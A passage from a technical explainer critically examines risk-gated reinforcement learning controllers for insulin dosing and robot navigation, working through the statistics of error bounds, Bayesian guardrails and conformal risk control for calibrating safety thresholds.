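The shift raised both values in the example, by 0.30 and 0.45, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a conservative correction that prevents overestimation in high-risk regions. It does favour the safer of two doses when the critics are equally uncertain about both. But if errors are as large upwards as downwards, the shift is positive for every estimated risk below 0.5, and the hard gate excludes doses with an estimated risk above 0.25. The soft gate therefore gives every admissible dose a bonus that grows with the critics'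 disagreement. Of two doses with an estimated risk of 0.05, one with possible errors of ±0.5 gains 0.45 and one with ±1.0 gains 0.90. A dose the device has rarely tried could outrank a familiar one for this reason alone. Favouring such doses may be useful while the device is learning in a simulator, but it is harder to defend in a patient.

The intervention part of the theorem does not depend on the ranking, because the error bound covers every admissible dose. A designer could also make the agreement part hold by defining the unconstrained policy as the one with the highest soft-gated value. Agreement with that policy would be less interesting, because it already takes risk into account.

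### Results on simulated patients

Liu and colleagues tested the controller in an open-source version of the UVa/Padova simulator, a model of glucose metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. They report results for adults and adolescents separately, with ten virtual patients. Each patient ate four meals a day. They trained the controller on each patient for one simulated month, then had it treat the same patient for 14 days.

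The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The table compares the risk-gated controller with four of its six competitors, and all figures are percentages of time. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without a safety constraint, and Safe-PPO is a version modified for safety. PID is a classical feedback controller that doesn't use learning.

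| Controller | Adults: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 71.6 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 | 65.7 | 13.8 | 20.5 |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 20.4 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 66.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
| Belief-based planner | 74.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 56.9 | 10.0 | 33.1 |

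The risk-gated controller had the highest time in range in both groups. In adults, however, glucose was below 70 for about an hour a day, compared with about half an hour with PPO, even though the gate is supposed to prevent low glucose. The improvement in time in range came from less high glucose, which is not a violation under the theory.

Adolescents did better with the gate than with PPO on all three measures, but their glucose was still below 70 for more than two and a half hours a day. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, a study of people using a partly automated insulin system, cites a recommended limit of 4% of time below range. The adult result is just over this limit, and the adolescent result is nearly three times the limit.

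Liu and colleagues compare the controllers by their average rank on three measures, and the risk-gated controller comes first in both groups. Low glucose counts for only a third of this average. Among adults, the risk-gated controller ranks first of seven on time in range, second on high glucose and fourth on low glucose.

The differences are also small compared with the variation in the results. For adults, average time in range differed by 4.7 points between the gate and PPO, with standard deviations of 12.0 points for the gate and 16.9 for PPO. The cohort averages cannot show a reliable advantage, though a patient-by-patient comparison might.

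It is also hard to tell how much of the result is due to the learned gate. The controller had additional hard-coded shields that guarded against the same event as the gate by withholding insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling. At the start of training, a rule-based teacher policy chose the doses, and its cases stayed in the training data. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the record, the threshold and the number of critics, but reported no run without the gate or without the shields.

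The threshold runs provide some evidence that the gate matters. Raising the threshold could substantially increase the time below 70, which would be unlikely if the shields alone were limiting that time. Changing the number of critics made little difference, so reversals like the one between doses A and B may have been rare or harmless in these patients.

### Results on navigation tasks

The same design also controlled a simulated robot in two tasks from Safety-Gym, a family of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. In SafetyPointGoal1, the robot drives to a series of goals and incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area. In SafetyPointCircle1, it earns a reward for moving along a circle and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary.

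Compared with PPO, the gate reduced the average cost from 109.87 to 36.93 in the first task and from 278.48 to 106.47 in the second, but it also cut the reward by more than half in both. Researchers usually judge these tasks against a cost limit of 25. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which documents the current version of the benchmark, divides each cost by this limit, so a normalised cost above 1 means that a method exceeded the limit. The risk-gated controller's normalised costs were 1.48 and 4.26.

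Liu and colleagues emphasise reward per unit of cost, and their method ranked first on this measure in both tasks. However, the ratio does not reflect whether a method stayed within the cost limit. On the first task, a robot that earned a reward of 30 at a cost of 200 would score higher than the gate, even though its cost would be eight times the limit.

The competing methods also performed much worse in this study than in published benchmarks. The table compares three methods that use constrained training. Each cell gives the normalised reward, where PPO scores 1, followed by the normalised cost.

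| Method | Goal task: Liu and colleagues | Goal task: *Safety-Gymnasium* | Circle task: Liu and colleagues | Circle task: *Safety-Gymnasium* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 0.47; 1.48 | – | 0.43; 4.26 | – |
| PPO-Lag | 0.87; 3.61 | 0.47; 1.50 | 0.92; 10.58 | 0.86; 0.93 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.32; 7.81 | 0.72; 0.91 | 0.26; 4.30 | 1.67; 1.35 |
| FOCOPS | 0.24; 12.37 | 0.56; 1.32 | 0.29; 3.76 | 0.84; 0.89 |

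In *Safety-Gymnasium*, PPO-Lag does about as well on the goal task as the risk-gated controller. On the circle task, it earns about twice the gate's normalised reward and stays within the limit. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark from a library of safe learning methods, TRPO-Lag reached a reward of 18.51 and a cost of 22.98 after 10 million training steps on the goal task, compared with 5.39 and 36.93 for the gate.

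These comparisons are rough, because training lengths and software versions may differ. Liu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop without a separate graphics processor, so the competing methods may have had too little training. If every method had the same short training, the results could mean that a risk gate learns quickly, which would be useful, but they would not show that it beats well-trained alternatives. The results for TRPO-Lag and another method, RCPO, are also identical to the last digit on both tasks, which suggests that one set of runs was reported twice by mistake.

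### How accurate was the risk estimate?

The guarantee depends on the error bound, so the most relevant experiment is the test of the risk predictor for glucose. At each step, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted risk with a score they calculated afterwards, using the same formula but with the actual glucose response in place of the predicted one. The two scores fell on the same side of the threshold 98.12% of the time, and their average difference was 0.0055.

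This checks the controller against its own definition of risk, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the predictor forecasts the next glucose response well, but not that the score matches the probability of a violation. Forecasting that response may be fairly easy, because glucose changes little in three minutes.

There is reason to doubt that the predicted risk is an accurate probability. It was above 0.25 in 47.6% of steps, so if it were accurate, a violation would have followed at least 0.25 × 47.6%, or about 12%, of steps. Adults had glucose below 70 only 4.2% of the time. The comparison is inexact because the predictor may look further ahead than one step, but the score seems to measure something broader than the chance of low glucose.

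The 47.6% figure also raises a question about the theorem's third assumption, that some dose is admissible. The check requires the glucose response that followed, so it presumably covers the doses the device gave. The device gives a dose whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold only if no dose qualifies. If the check does cover those doses, the assumption failed at nearly half of all decisions, and the guarantee that a replacement's risk is at most τ + ε did not apply to them.

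The errors near the threshold were also mostly in one direction. The later score exceeded the threshold in 49.27% of steps, 1.67 percentage points more often than the prediction did. The two scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold in 1.88% of steps, so the predictor missed a high score in about 1.78% of steps and gave a false alarm in about 0.10%. At 480 decisions a day, that is eight or nine misses a day and one false alarm every two days. The average signed error was almost zero even though the predictions were biased at the threshold, where the gate makes its decision.

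The theorem needs a limit on the largest error, and the published averages show that the largest error was much bigger than the typical one. The average error was 0.0055 and the root-mean-square error was 0.0197. The mean of the squared errors cannot exceed the largest error times the average error, so the largest error was at least 0.0197² / 0.0055, or about 0.07. A month of training gives 14,400 decisions per patient, for which the formula from the worked example would put ε at about 0.011. The largest error was at least six times that value, even when measured against the controller's own score.

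### A test of the guarantee itself

None of these experiments measured how often the gate agreed or intervened and compared the result with ε and δ. Such a test would have to repeat the training many times, because δ is the share of training datasets that produce a bad model. When Liu and colleagues repeated runs, they used three random seeds. Even if 20% of trained models were bad, three runs would produce no bad models about half the time.

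Thomas and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a different insulin problem. Their algorithm adjusts two numbers in the formula for a mealtime dose. It replaces the doctor's settings only if the data indicate, with δ = 0.05, that the change will not increase low glucose. They ran 200 trials on one virtual adult from the same family of simulators and recorded how often the algorithm changed the settings and how often a change made low glucose more common.

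The algorithm never made low glucose more common in any trial. A version without the safety check often made it more common when it had little data, even though its reward penalised low glucose, and its failure rate dropped to 5% only after about 75 days of data. The safe version took 100 to 150 days to start changing the treatment frequently. The experiment therefore measured both the reliability of the guarantee and the delay it causes. Although the experiment covered a single patient and the algorithm relied on a statistical test that is only approximately valid for such data, the experiment compared the failure rate directly with δ.

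A similar test of the risk gate would train the value function and risk model on many independent datasets. For each trained device, researchers would estimate the true risk of the proposed dose and its replacement by sampling hidden conditions that fit the same record and running each one forward in the simulator. They could then count the devices whose estimates were ever wrong by more than ε, and those that allowed a dose with risk above τ + ε.

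If no device failed, 59 datasets would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 5%. Checking the conditional guarantee that Liu and colleagues state would take many more datasets, because only devices that make an unsafe proposal count towards it. If 4% of devices made one, researchers would need nearly 1,500.

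## How is the error bound on the risk estimate obtained, and how much data does it need?

An error bound usually comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For one situation and one dose, 1,000 labeled cases bring ε down to about 0.043. The theorem requires a bound that holds for every situation and dose at once, which takes far more data and, if the readings are continuous, assumptions about how risk varies. Some error remains however much data the clinic collects, because the risk model uses only a short stretch of the patient's history.

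### One situation and one dose

Suppose a clinic has n independent cases with the same situation and the same dose. It labels a case 1 if a violation followed and 0 if not, and its estimated risk ρ̂ is the average label. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the error bound in four steps:

1. Pick any positive number s. The estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when e^(sn(ρ̂ − ρ)) is at least e^(snε). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the first quantity divided by the second.
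2. Because the cases are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one per case. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8), because every label lies between 0 and 1.
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(n(s²/8 − sε)). The best choice, s = 4ε, turns this into e^(−2nε²).
4. The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the probability of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

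Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula that Liu and colleagues use:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

A designer who worries only about underestimates can skip step 4 and replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this lowers ε from 0.043 to 0.039. The one-sided version is enough for the intervention guarantee and the limit on the risk of admitted doses, since both can fail only if the model underestimates a risk.

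### Every situation at once

The glucose controller of Liu and colleagues summarises recent history as the current reading, its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of the insulin still active. If a designer sorts the reading, the trend and the active insulin into ten bands each, and there are three possible previous doses and three possible new ones, there are 9,000 combinations. Suppose we round this up to 10,000 cells and the clinic has 1,000 cases in each.

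If each cell has its own failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality allows an average of up to 500 cells to have estimates that are wrong by more than 0.043. The theorem's error bound fails if even one cell does. The usual remedy is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of K cells gets a failure probability of δ/K, the probability of a large error anywhere is at most δ. The error bound becomes

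ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n) = √(ln 400,000 / 2000) ≈ 0.080

So ε less than doubles, because it depends on the number of cells only through a logarithm. Filling the cells is harder. The clinic needs 10 million labeled cases, or about 57 years of readings from one patient, spread evenly across the cells.

Real cases cluster in ordinary situations, so some cells have few. A cell with only ten cases has an error bound of 0.80, which is nearly useless. With τ = 0.25, the stricter gate from earlier, which adds ε to the estimate, could not admit a dose until its cell had 104 cases, even if no violation had ever followed. A designer can avoid applying the worst cell's ε everywhere by giving each cell an interval based on its own number of cases, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) does. A cell with no cases gets the whole range from 0 to 1. This method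 needs no union bound because the interval only has to be right with a stated probability for a randomly drawn new patient record. A risk gate needs a stronger guarantee, since the unconstrained policy might keep proposing doses in the cells where the interval is wrong.

Liu and colleagues present the formula for a single probability as an example of a bound that covers every situation. They also mention bounds based on Rademacher complexity or VC dimension, two measures of how flexible a family of models is. Such bounds typically hold for every model in the family, but they limit only a model's average error over the population. A model with an average error of 0.01 could be wrong by 0.50 in 2% of cases.

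### Rare harms need a different bound

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that the labels lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for as much random variation as there would be at a risk of 50%. When violations are rare, the labels vary much less, and a bound that takes this into account needs far fewer cases.

Suppose the clinic wants to show that a dose has a risk of at most 1%, and it sees no violations in n independent trials. If the true risk were above 1%, the probability of seeing no violations would be less than 0.99ⁿ. Since 0.99ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 299, 299 trials without a violation are enough for 95% confidence. This is an exact binomial bound, because it uses the actual probability of the observed count. The one-sided Hoeffding bound takes about 15,000 trials to give the same guarantee, because √(ln 20 / 2n) must be at most 0.01.

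| With no violations and δ = 0.05 | Exact binomial | One-sided Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to show a risk of at most 1% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| Trials to show a risk of at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| Upper limit on risk after 1,000 trials | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| The same limit for 10,000 cells at once | 1.2% | 7.8% |

The last row shows that the choice of inequality can matter more than the number of situations. Even after a union bound over 10,000 cells, the exact method gives a lower limit than Hoeffding gives for a single cell.

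*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that try to make AI systems behave harmfully. AdvBench, a set of 520 test prompts, is large enough to support a claim about a 1% harm rate. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate, so a claim about one harm in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a harmful result.

These numbers apply only if the test produces no violations. A single violation raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 trials to 473. A dose with a true risk of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time, so a clinic that wants to approve such doses reliably has to plan a longer test.

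*agent-risk* (2026), a paper on testing changes to AI agents, gives a lower limit on how long. Suppose a test approves an agent whose harm rate is above a limit r with probability at most δ, and approves one with a lower rate q with probability at least 1 − b. If the agent's rate is q, the expected number of trials is at least

kl(1 − b, δ) / kl(q, r), where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

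With r = 1%, δ = 0.05 and b = 0.10, showing that a true rate of 0.5% is below the limit takes at least 1,500 trials on average, and a true rate of 0.9% takes at least 45,000. A better inequality cannot lower these minimums, which grow roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and the limit.

### The limit for continuous readings

So far, the clinic could count many cases in the same situation. But if a sensor reports glucose on a continuous scale, no two records are exactly alike, so the clinic has at most one label, 0 or 1, for any particular record.

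Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that this problem has no solution without further assumptions. She considers any distribution-free method that turns training data into an interval for the risk of a new case. Distribution-free means that the interval contains the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever process produced the data. If no record has a positive probability of occurring twice, the interval must also contain the actual outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1 − δ.

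The reason is that two different worlds can produce the same data. In one, every patient has a 10% risk of a violation. In the other, there is an enormous list of patient records, each with a fixed outcome, and 10% of those outcomes are violations. A clinic that draws a few thousand cases from the list will almost never draw the same record twice, so it cannot tell which world it is in. But in the second world each record's true risk is either 0% or 100%, so an interval that is valid in both worlds has to allow for those values as well as 10%.

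Barber also calculated how long the intervals must be on average. If the true risk is the same for everyone and δ = 0.05, her formula gives these minimums:

| True risk | Minimum average length of the interval |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 |

The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so a million cases are no better than a thousand. The short intervals for rare harms are also less useful than they look, because the guarantee allows the interval to miss the true risk in 5% of new cases. If only 1% of cases are dangerous, the interval can miss the true risk in all of them.

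Many real datasets fall between the two extremes, with a large but finite number of possible situations. Let M be the number of situations needed to account for most cases, and n the sample size. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found that if M is much larger than n², the intervals cannot shrink, because hardly any situation occurs twice in the data. If M is much smaller than n², they can shrink, at best in proportion to M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

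A risk model's overall error can be estimated even when most situations never appear in the data. The method starts with any risk model and uses situations that occur at least twice to separate the model's error from the randomness of the labels. It then estimates how large the error is overall. One month of the insulin device's decisions gives n = 14,400, so n² is about 200 million. Eight readings in ten bands each already give 100 million combinations, although far fewer may account for most cases. The method gives every interval the same width and averages over new cases, so it does not provide the bound on the largest error that the theorem requires.

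### What smoothness buys

One response is to estimate something easier, the average risk across similar situations. Angelopoulos and colleagues group situations into bins and estimate the average risk in each bin. They also describe a version without sharp boundaries, which takes a weighted average over nearby situations. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in both versions without assuming anything about how risk varies. But a bin with an average risk of 0.04 could contain nine harmless situations for every one with a risk of 0.40. The result limits average risk over a population, which a designer can also do by calibrating the threshold, but it doesn't limit the risk of a single decision.

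If the designer knows that risk is smooth enough to vary by at most 0.02 within any bin, the bin's average is within 0.02 of the risk in every situation it contains. With 10,000 bins of 1,000 cases each, the error bound for every situation is then 0.080 + 0.02 = 0.10. Narrower bins reduce the second term but leave fewer cases in each bin, which increases the first.

The best compromise depends on how many features describe a situation. Barber lists typical rates at which the average error of a risk model with d features shrinks as the number of cases, n, grows. The last two columns show how many times more data the clinic needs to halve that error.

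| Assumption | Average error shrinks like | 4 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk follows a known type of formula, such as a logistic curve | √(d/n) | 4 | 4 |
| Risk is smooth, with no sudden changes in slope | n^(−2/(4+d)) | 16 | 64 |
| Risk has a limited slope | n^(−1/(2+d)) | 64 | 1,024 |

The clinic cannot learn from the data which row applies. Lee and Barber note that intervals can shrink at the best rate for a given degree of smoothness only if that degree is known. The designer has to justify the assumed smoothness from physiology, which is difficult for low glucose because the probability that the next reading is below 70 may rise from almost 0 to almost 1 as the current reading falls by a few milligrams per decilitre. Risk therefore changes fastest near the floor, where the gate's decisions matter most.

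A Gaussian process is a more flexible way to assume smoothness. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the risks of two situations are related given the distance between them. The model then produces an estimate and a standard deviation for every situation, including those without data. Under suitable conditions, the true risk differs from the estimate by at most a fixed multiple of the standard deviation in all situations at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Each situation therefore has its own error bound, which is narrow for an ordinary morning and wide for a marathon. The conditions include a limit on how irregular the true risk can be relative to the kernel. If the designer sets that limit too low, the bounds will be too narrow, and the designer may not be able to tell from the model's output.

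### Error that more data does not remove

The risk model uses only the last W steps of the patient's history, so two histories with the same last 24 minutes get the same estimate. If the true risk is 0.05 for one and 0.35 for the other, the estimate is wrong by at least 0.15 for one of them. With more data, the estimate converges to the average risk of all histories that end in that window. This average depends on which histories are common in the data, and therefore on the policy that collected them.

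Liu and colleagues have an assumption that limits this error. They suppose that the distant past fades exponentially, so that the full history and the last W steps lead to similar beliefs about the patient's hidden condition. The probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any event differ by at most Cγ^W, where C is a constant and γ is a forgetting rate between 0 and 1. Since the next violation is such an event, its probability also differs by at most Cγ^W. The full error bound is therefore

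ε = sampling error + Cγ^W

They include a term of this kind in their bound on long-run value but leave it out of Assumption 10, which the theorem relies on. Assumption 10 requires ε to approach zero as the number of cases grows. With a fixed window, ε can't approach zero if even two histories share a window but differ in risk. The claim that the gray zone vanishes with unlimited data therefore holds only if the window also grows.

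The missing term could be large. If, for illustration, C = 1 and the influence of the past halves every hour, Cγ^W is still 0.76 after 24 minutes, which allows almost any error. Reducing it to 0.01 would take a window of about 6.6 hours, or 133 readings. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but injected insulin and meals act for hours, so a 24-minute record probably leaves out much of the relevant history.

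A longer window also increases the sampling error. With ten bands for glucose and three doses, each additional step multiplies the number of cells by 30. Liu and colleagues' bound on value does not account for this increase, because its statistical term depends only on the number of cases. A well-chosen summary would add fewer cells. Their estimate of active insulin can summarize earlier doses in a single number, but not an earlier meal.

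### When cases are not independent

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent cases, but readings taken three minutes apart are far from independent. If a patient's glucose stays low for an hour and a half, the clinic records 30 violations, which are closer to one event than to 30 separate ones.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the correlated ones. Suppose the labels of consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further step. The average of n labels then has about the same variance as the average of n × (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95), or n/39, independent labels. A month of 14,400 decisions is therefore equivalent to about 369 independent cases. Using 369 in the formula raises ε from 0.011 to 0.071. This is only a rule of thumb, because matching the variance does not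 make Hoeffding's inequality valid for correlated labels.

Liu and colleagues sketch a rigorous way to handle dependence between readings. They assume that this dependence decays exponentially with the distance between readings, and suggest cutting the record into blocks and keeping every second one. The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the block averages. They say this gives the same rate of convergence with an effective sample size in place of n, but do not calculate that size for their data.

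If the dependence between readings halves every hour, blocks of about half a day might be long enough. A month of data then provides only 30 usable blocks, and the formula gives ε ≈ 0.25, as large as the default threshold. This is pessimistic, because it treats all the readings in a half-day as if they could be copies of one another. It also covers only one overall probability, before any division into cells. More readings from the same patient reduce the error bound only slowly, and they do little to show how the device would work for someone new. The relevant sample size for new patients is closer to the number of patients studied, and ten independent patients give an error bound of 0.43.

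### Taking the worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* replaces the separate error bound with a cautious estimate of the risk itself. The designer lists theories, each a complete account of how the patient might respond, and gives each a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule turns these into posterior probabilities. The guardrail takes the highest risk that any plausible theory assigns to the proposed action and blocks the action if that risk exceeds a cutoff.

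The method ranks theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction κ (α in the paper) of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The table shows an invented example for one dose.

| Theory | Posterior | Fraction of the total so far | Risk of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
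| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With κ = 0.10, only A and B are plausible, so the cautious estimate is 0.12 and a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.25 allows the dose. With κ = 0.05, C is also plausible, so the estimate rises to 0.40 and the guardrail blocks the dose.

Let P be the prior probability of the true theory. The paper proves that if κ < δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the cautious estimate, at any time and for any situation or action. The proof has three steps:

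1. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability does not increase on average as data arrive.
2. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to whole sequences, then limits how far the posterior can fall. The probability that it ever drops below δP is at most δ.
3. Since κ < δP, the true theory otherwise keeps a posterior above κ. The combined probability in the test is at most 1, so the true theory stays on the plausible list, and the highest risk on that list is at least the true risk.

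None of these steps requires independent cases or a union bound over situations. Data about one situation can also reduce uncertainty about another, because each theory makes predictions about both.

The data requirement now depends on how different the theories are. Suppose there are 1,024 theories with equal prior probabilities and δ = 0.05, so κ must be below about 0.00005. If a wrong theory assigns a risk of 0.40 to a dose whose true risk is 0.10, about 44 independent trials of that dose are typically enough to drop the theory from the list. If it assigns a risk of 0.12, this takes about 5,000 trials. A theory that is wrong only about untried doses stays on the list indefinitely, so the guardrail may keep refusing an untried dose that is harmless.

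The argument depends on the true theory being among the candidates. The paper gives an example with a fair coin and only two theories, one in which the coin is biased towards heads and one in which it is equally biased towards tails. However many times the coin is tossed, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

### How the cautious estimate performed

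The experiment used an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions. The average reward of each action depended on ten known yes-or-no features and ten hidden yes-or-no weights. Each of the 1,024 possible sets of weights was a theory, and all had equal prior probability. A reward above a fixed limit caused an explosion and ended the run, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each run lasted at most 25 steps, and the results cover 10,000 runs.

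The guardrail rarely blocked anything when κ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. It was the overcautious guardrail described earlier when κ was close to 0. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that uses the posterior-weighted average risk over all theories. It sometimes had more explosions and less reward than the simpler one, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to use the worst plausible theory instead of the average, at least in a problem this small, where the true theory is certain to be on the list.

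A separate test measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − κ/P(v*), where v* is the true set of weights and P(v*) is 1/1,024 in this test. The guaranteed frequency is about 90% for κ = 0.0001, but for κ above roughly 0.001 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The observed frequency was well above the guarantee for larger values of κ.

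However, among actions with a true risk of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when κ was large. The high overall frequency came from less dangerous actions, whose risk is easier to overestimate. A gate most needs accurate estimates for the dangerous actions, so a designer should check those separately instead of relying on an overall success rate.

### Later work on the Bayesian approach

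Since κ has to be smaller than δP, the prior matters a great deal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes favouring theories that fit the data and have short descriptions. If each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. Because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of κ, such a small prior only raises the number needed to rule out the theory with a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.10 from 44 to about 320. Computation is the harder problem, since no one can check every theory of that length.

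*CIVeX* (2026) checks the actions of language agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, using a short list of candidate diagrams of what causes what. The system estimates an action's benefit under each diagram and approves the action only if the lower confidence limit is at least zero for all of them. If the true diagram is on the list, a harmful action can pass only when the limit under that diagram is wrong, which has probability at most δ, so adding more candidates requires no union bound. This limits the probability that an action is both harmful and approved, but not the share of approved actions that are harmful, which could be large if most proposed actions were harmful.

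Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior directly. The network would estimate how much an output raises the odds of harm compared with giving no answer, and a guardrail would withhold the output if the increase was too large. To allow for the network's own error, they add a margin to the decision limits, much as the stricter risk gate adds ε. They expect more computation to shrink this error for most queries that arise in use, but the network could still be overconfident about rare ones.

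Their guarantee also compares the network with the posterior, not the true risk. The posterior averages over theories instead of using the worst one, and it can only reflect hazards that the prior and the data give reason to expect. If no patient in the data drank alcohol, which can lower glucose hours later, even a perfect approximation of the posterior could underestimate the risk of an evening dose.

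## Can the switching threshold be calibrated on data instead?

The threshold can be calibrated on data if the designer accepts a limit on average risk instead of on the risk of each decision. The designer can then use the risk score only to rank cases, test thresholds on calibration data (labeled cases not used in training), and choose one by counting violations. This method doesn't need an error bound ε, and for a risk budget α of 5% it needs as few as 19 calibration cases.

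The score need not be an accurate probability, because doubling every score would double the calibrated threshold and leave the gate's decisions unchanged. Calibration therefore suits the glucose controller of Liu and colleagues, whose score was above 0.25 too often to be the probability of low glucose.

### Switching where it helps most

In May 2026, researchers proposed a method called risk-controlled post-processing. It is meant for organisations that want to make an existing decision policy safer while changing as few of its decisions as possible. The existing policy, or baseline, plays the role of the unconstrained policy. The aim is to

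maximise P(same action as the baseline), subject to P(violation) ≤ α

where both probabilities are averages over a population of cases.

Suppose for now that the true risks are known. Let ρ_b(x) be the risk of the baseline's action in case x, and ρ_f(x) the risk of the fallback's action, which is the least risky one available. Switching to the fallback reduces the risk by D(x) = ρ_b(x) − ρ_f(x).

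Using the fallback for every case gives the lowest possible average risk. If that risk is above α, no policy meets the limit. Otherwise, the policy can hand cases back to the baseline until the average risk reaches α. Each case handed back raises the average risk in proportion to D(x), but every case counts equally towards agreement, so the best policy starts with those with the smallest D(x). It therefore follows the baseline where D(x) is below some threshold t and switches to the fallback where D(x) is above it.

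These are not necessarily the cases where the baseline is most dangerous. The table shows an invented example with two equally common situations and α = 0.10.

| | Glucose rising after a meal | Glucose falling, insulin still active |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the baseline's dose | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Risk of the fallback's dose | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Risk reduction | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The baseline's average risk is 0.15. Switching only when glucose is falling, where the baseline is riskier, lowers the average to 0.14, which is still over budget. Switching only after meals lowers it to 0.095. A gate that ranks cases by the baseline's risk would have to switch in both situations to meet the budget, so it would never use the baseline. If the fallback had no risk, D(x) would equal ρ_b(x), and ranking by D(x) would be the same as ranking by the baseline's risk.

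The optimal policy in this example gives a dose with a risk of 0.18 even though one with a risk of 0.16 is available, because the objective doesn't reward reducing risk once the average is within budget.

### From a ranking to a threshold

In practice the true risks are unknown, so the method works with estimates:

1. On training data, fit a model of the probability that each action leads to a violation. The fallback takes the action with the lowest estimate, and a case's score is the estimated risk reduction.
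2. For each candidate threshold t, go through n calibration cases and count the violations V(t) that would occur if the baseline handled the cases with scores below t and the fallback handled the rest.
3. Choose the largest t for which (V(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α. If there is none, use the fallback every time.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the condition is (V(t) + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.05, which allows up to four violations. With fewer than 19 cases, even a threshold with no violations fails the condition, so the fallback handles every case.

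Step 2 requires knowing the outcome of both actions in every calibration case. This is easy in medical diagnosis, because once doctors know what a patient had, they can judge how bad each possible response would have been. An insulin record shows only what followed the dose the patient received, so a designer would need a simulator to estimate the outcome of the other action.

### Why four violations are allowed

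The selection rule comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). Its guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The loss must also be *monotone*, meaning that making the gate more cautious never turns a harmless case into a violation. This is true if the fallback is always safe, because lowering the threshold only replaces baseline decisions with safe ones.

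The proof imagines someone who can already see how the new case turns out:

1. This person chooses the largest threshold, t*, that keeps the violation rate over all n + 1 cases at or below α.
2. The real rule cannot see the new case, so it counts that case as a violation in advance. This is the extra 1 in the formula. The real threshold is therefore no higher than t*.
3. Because the loss is monotone, the new case is no more likely to be a violation under the real threshold than under t*.
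4. The choice of t* does not depend on the order of the cases, so the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability that it is one of the violations is at most α.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the score. If the fallback is safe, a useless ranking reduces agreement but not safety. Risk-controlled post-processing also has a proven bound on the lost agreement. Under some regularity conditions, the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks, with high probability, in proportion to 1/√n, apart from a term that reflects errors in the ranking.

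*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out that the guarantee is an average over both the new case and the draw of the calibration data. Suppose many clinics each calibrate a gate on their own 99 cases, with a safe fallback, no tied scores and a baseline whose risk is above 10%. The average true risk across clinics is then 5%, but about 44% of clinics get a threshold whose true risk is above 5%, and about 2.5% get one whose true risk is above 10%.

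### One violation for 95% confidence

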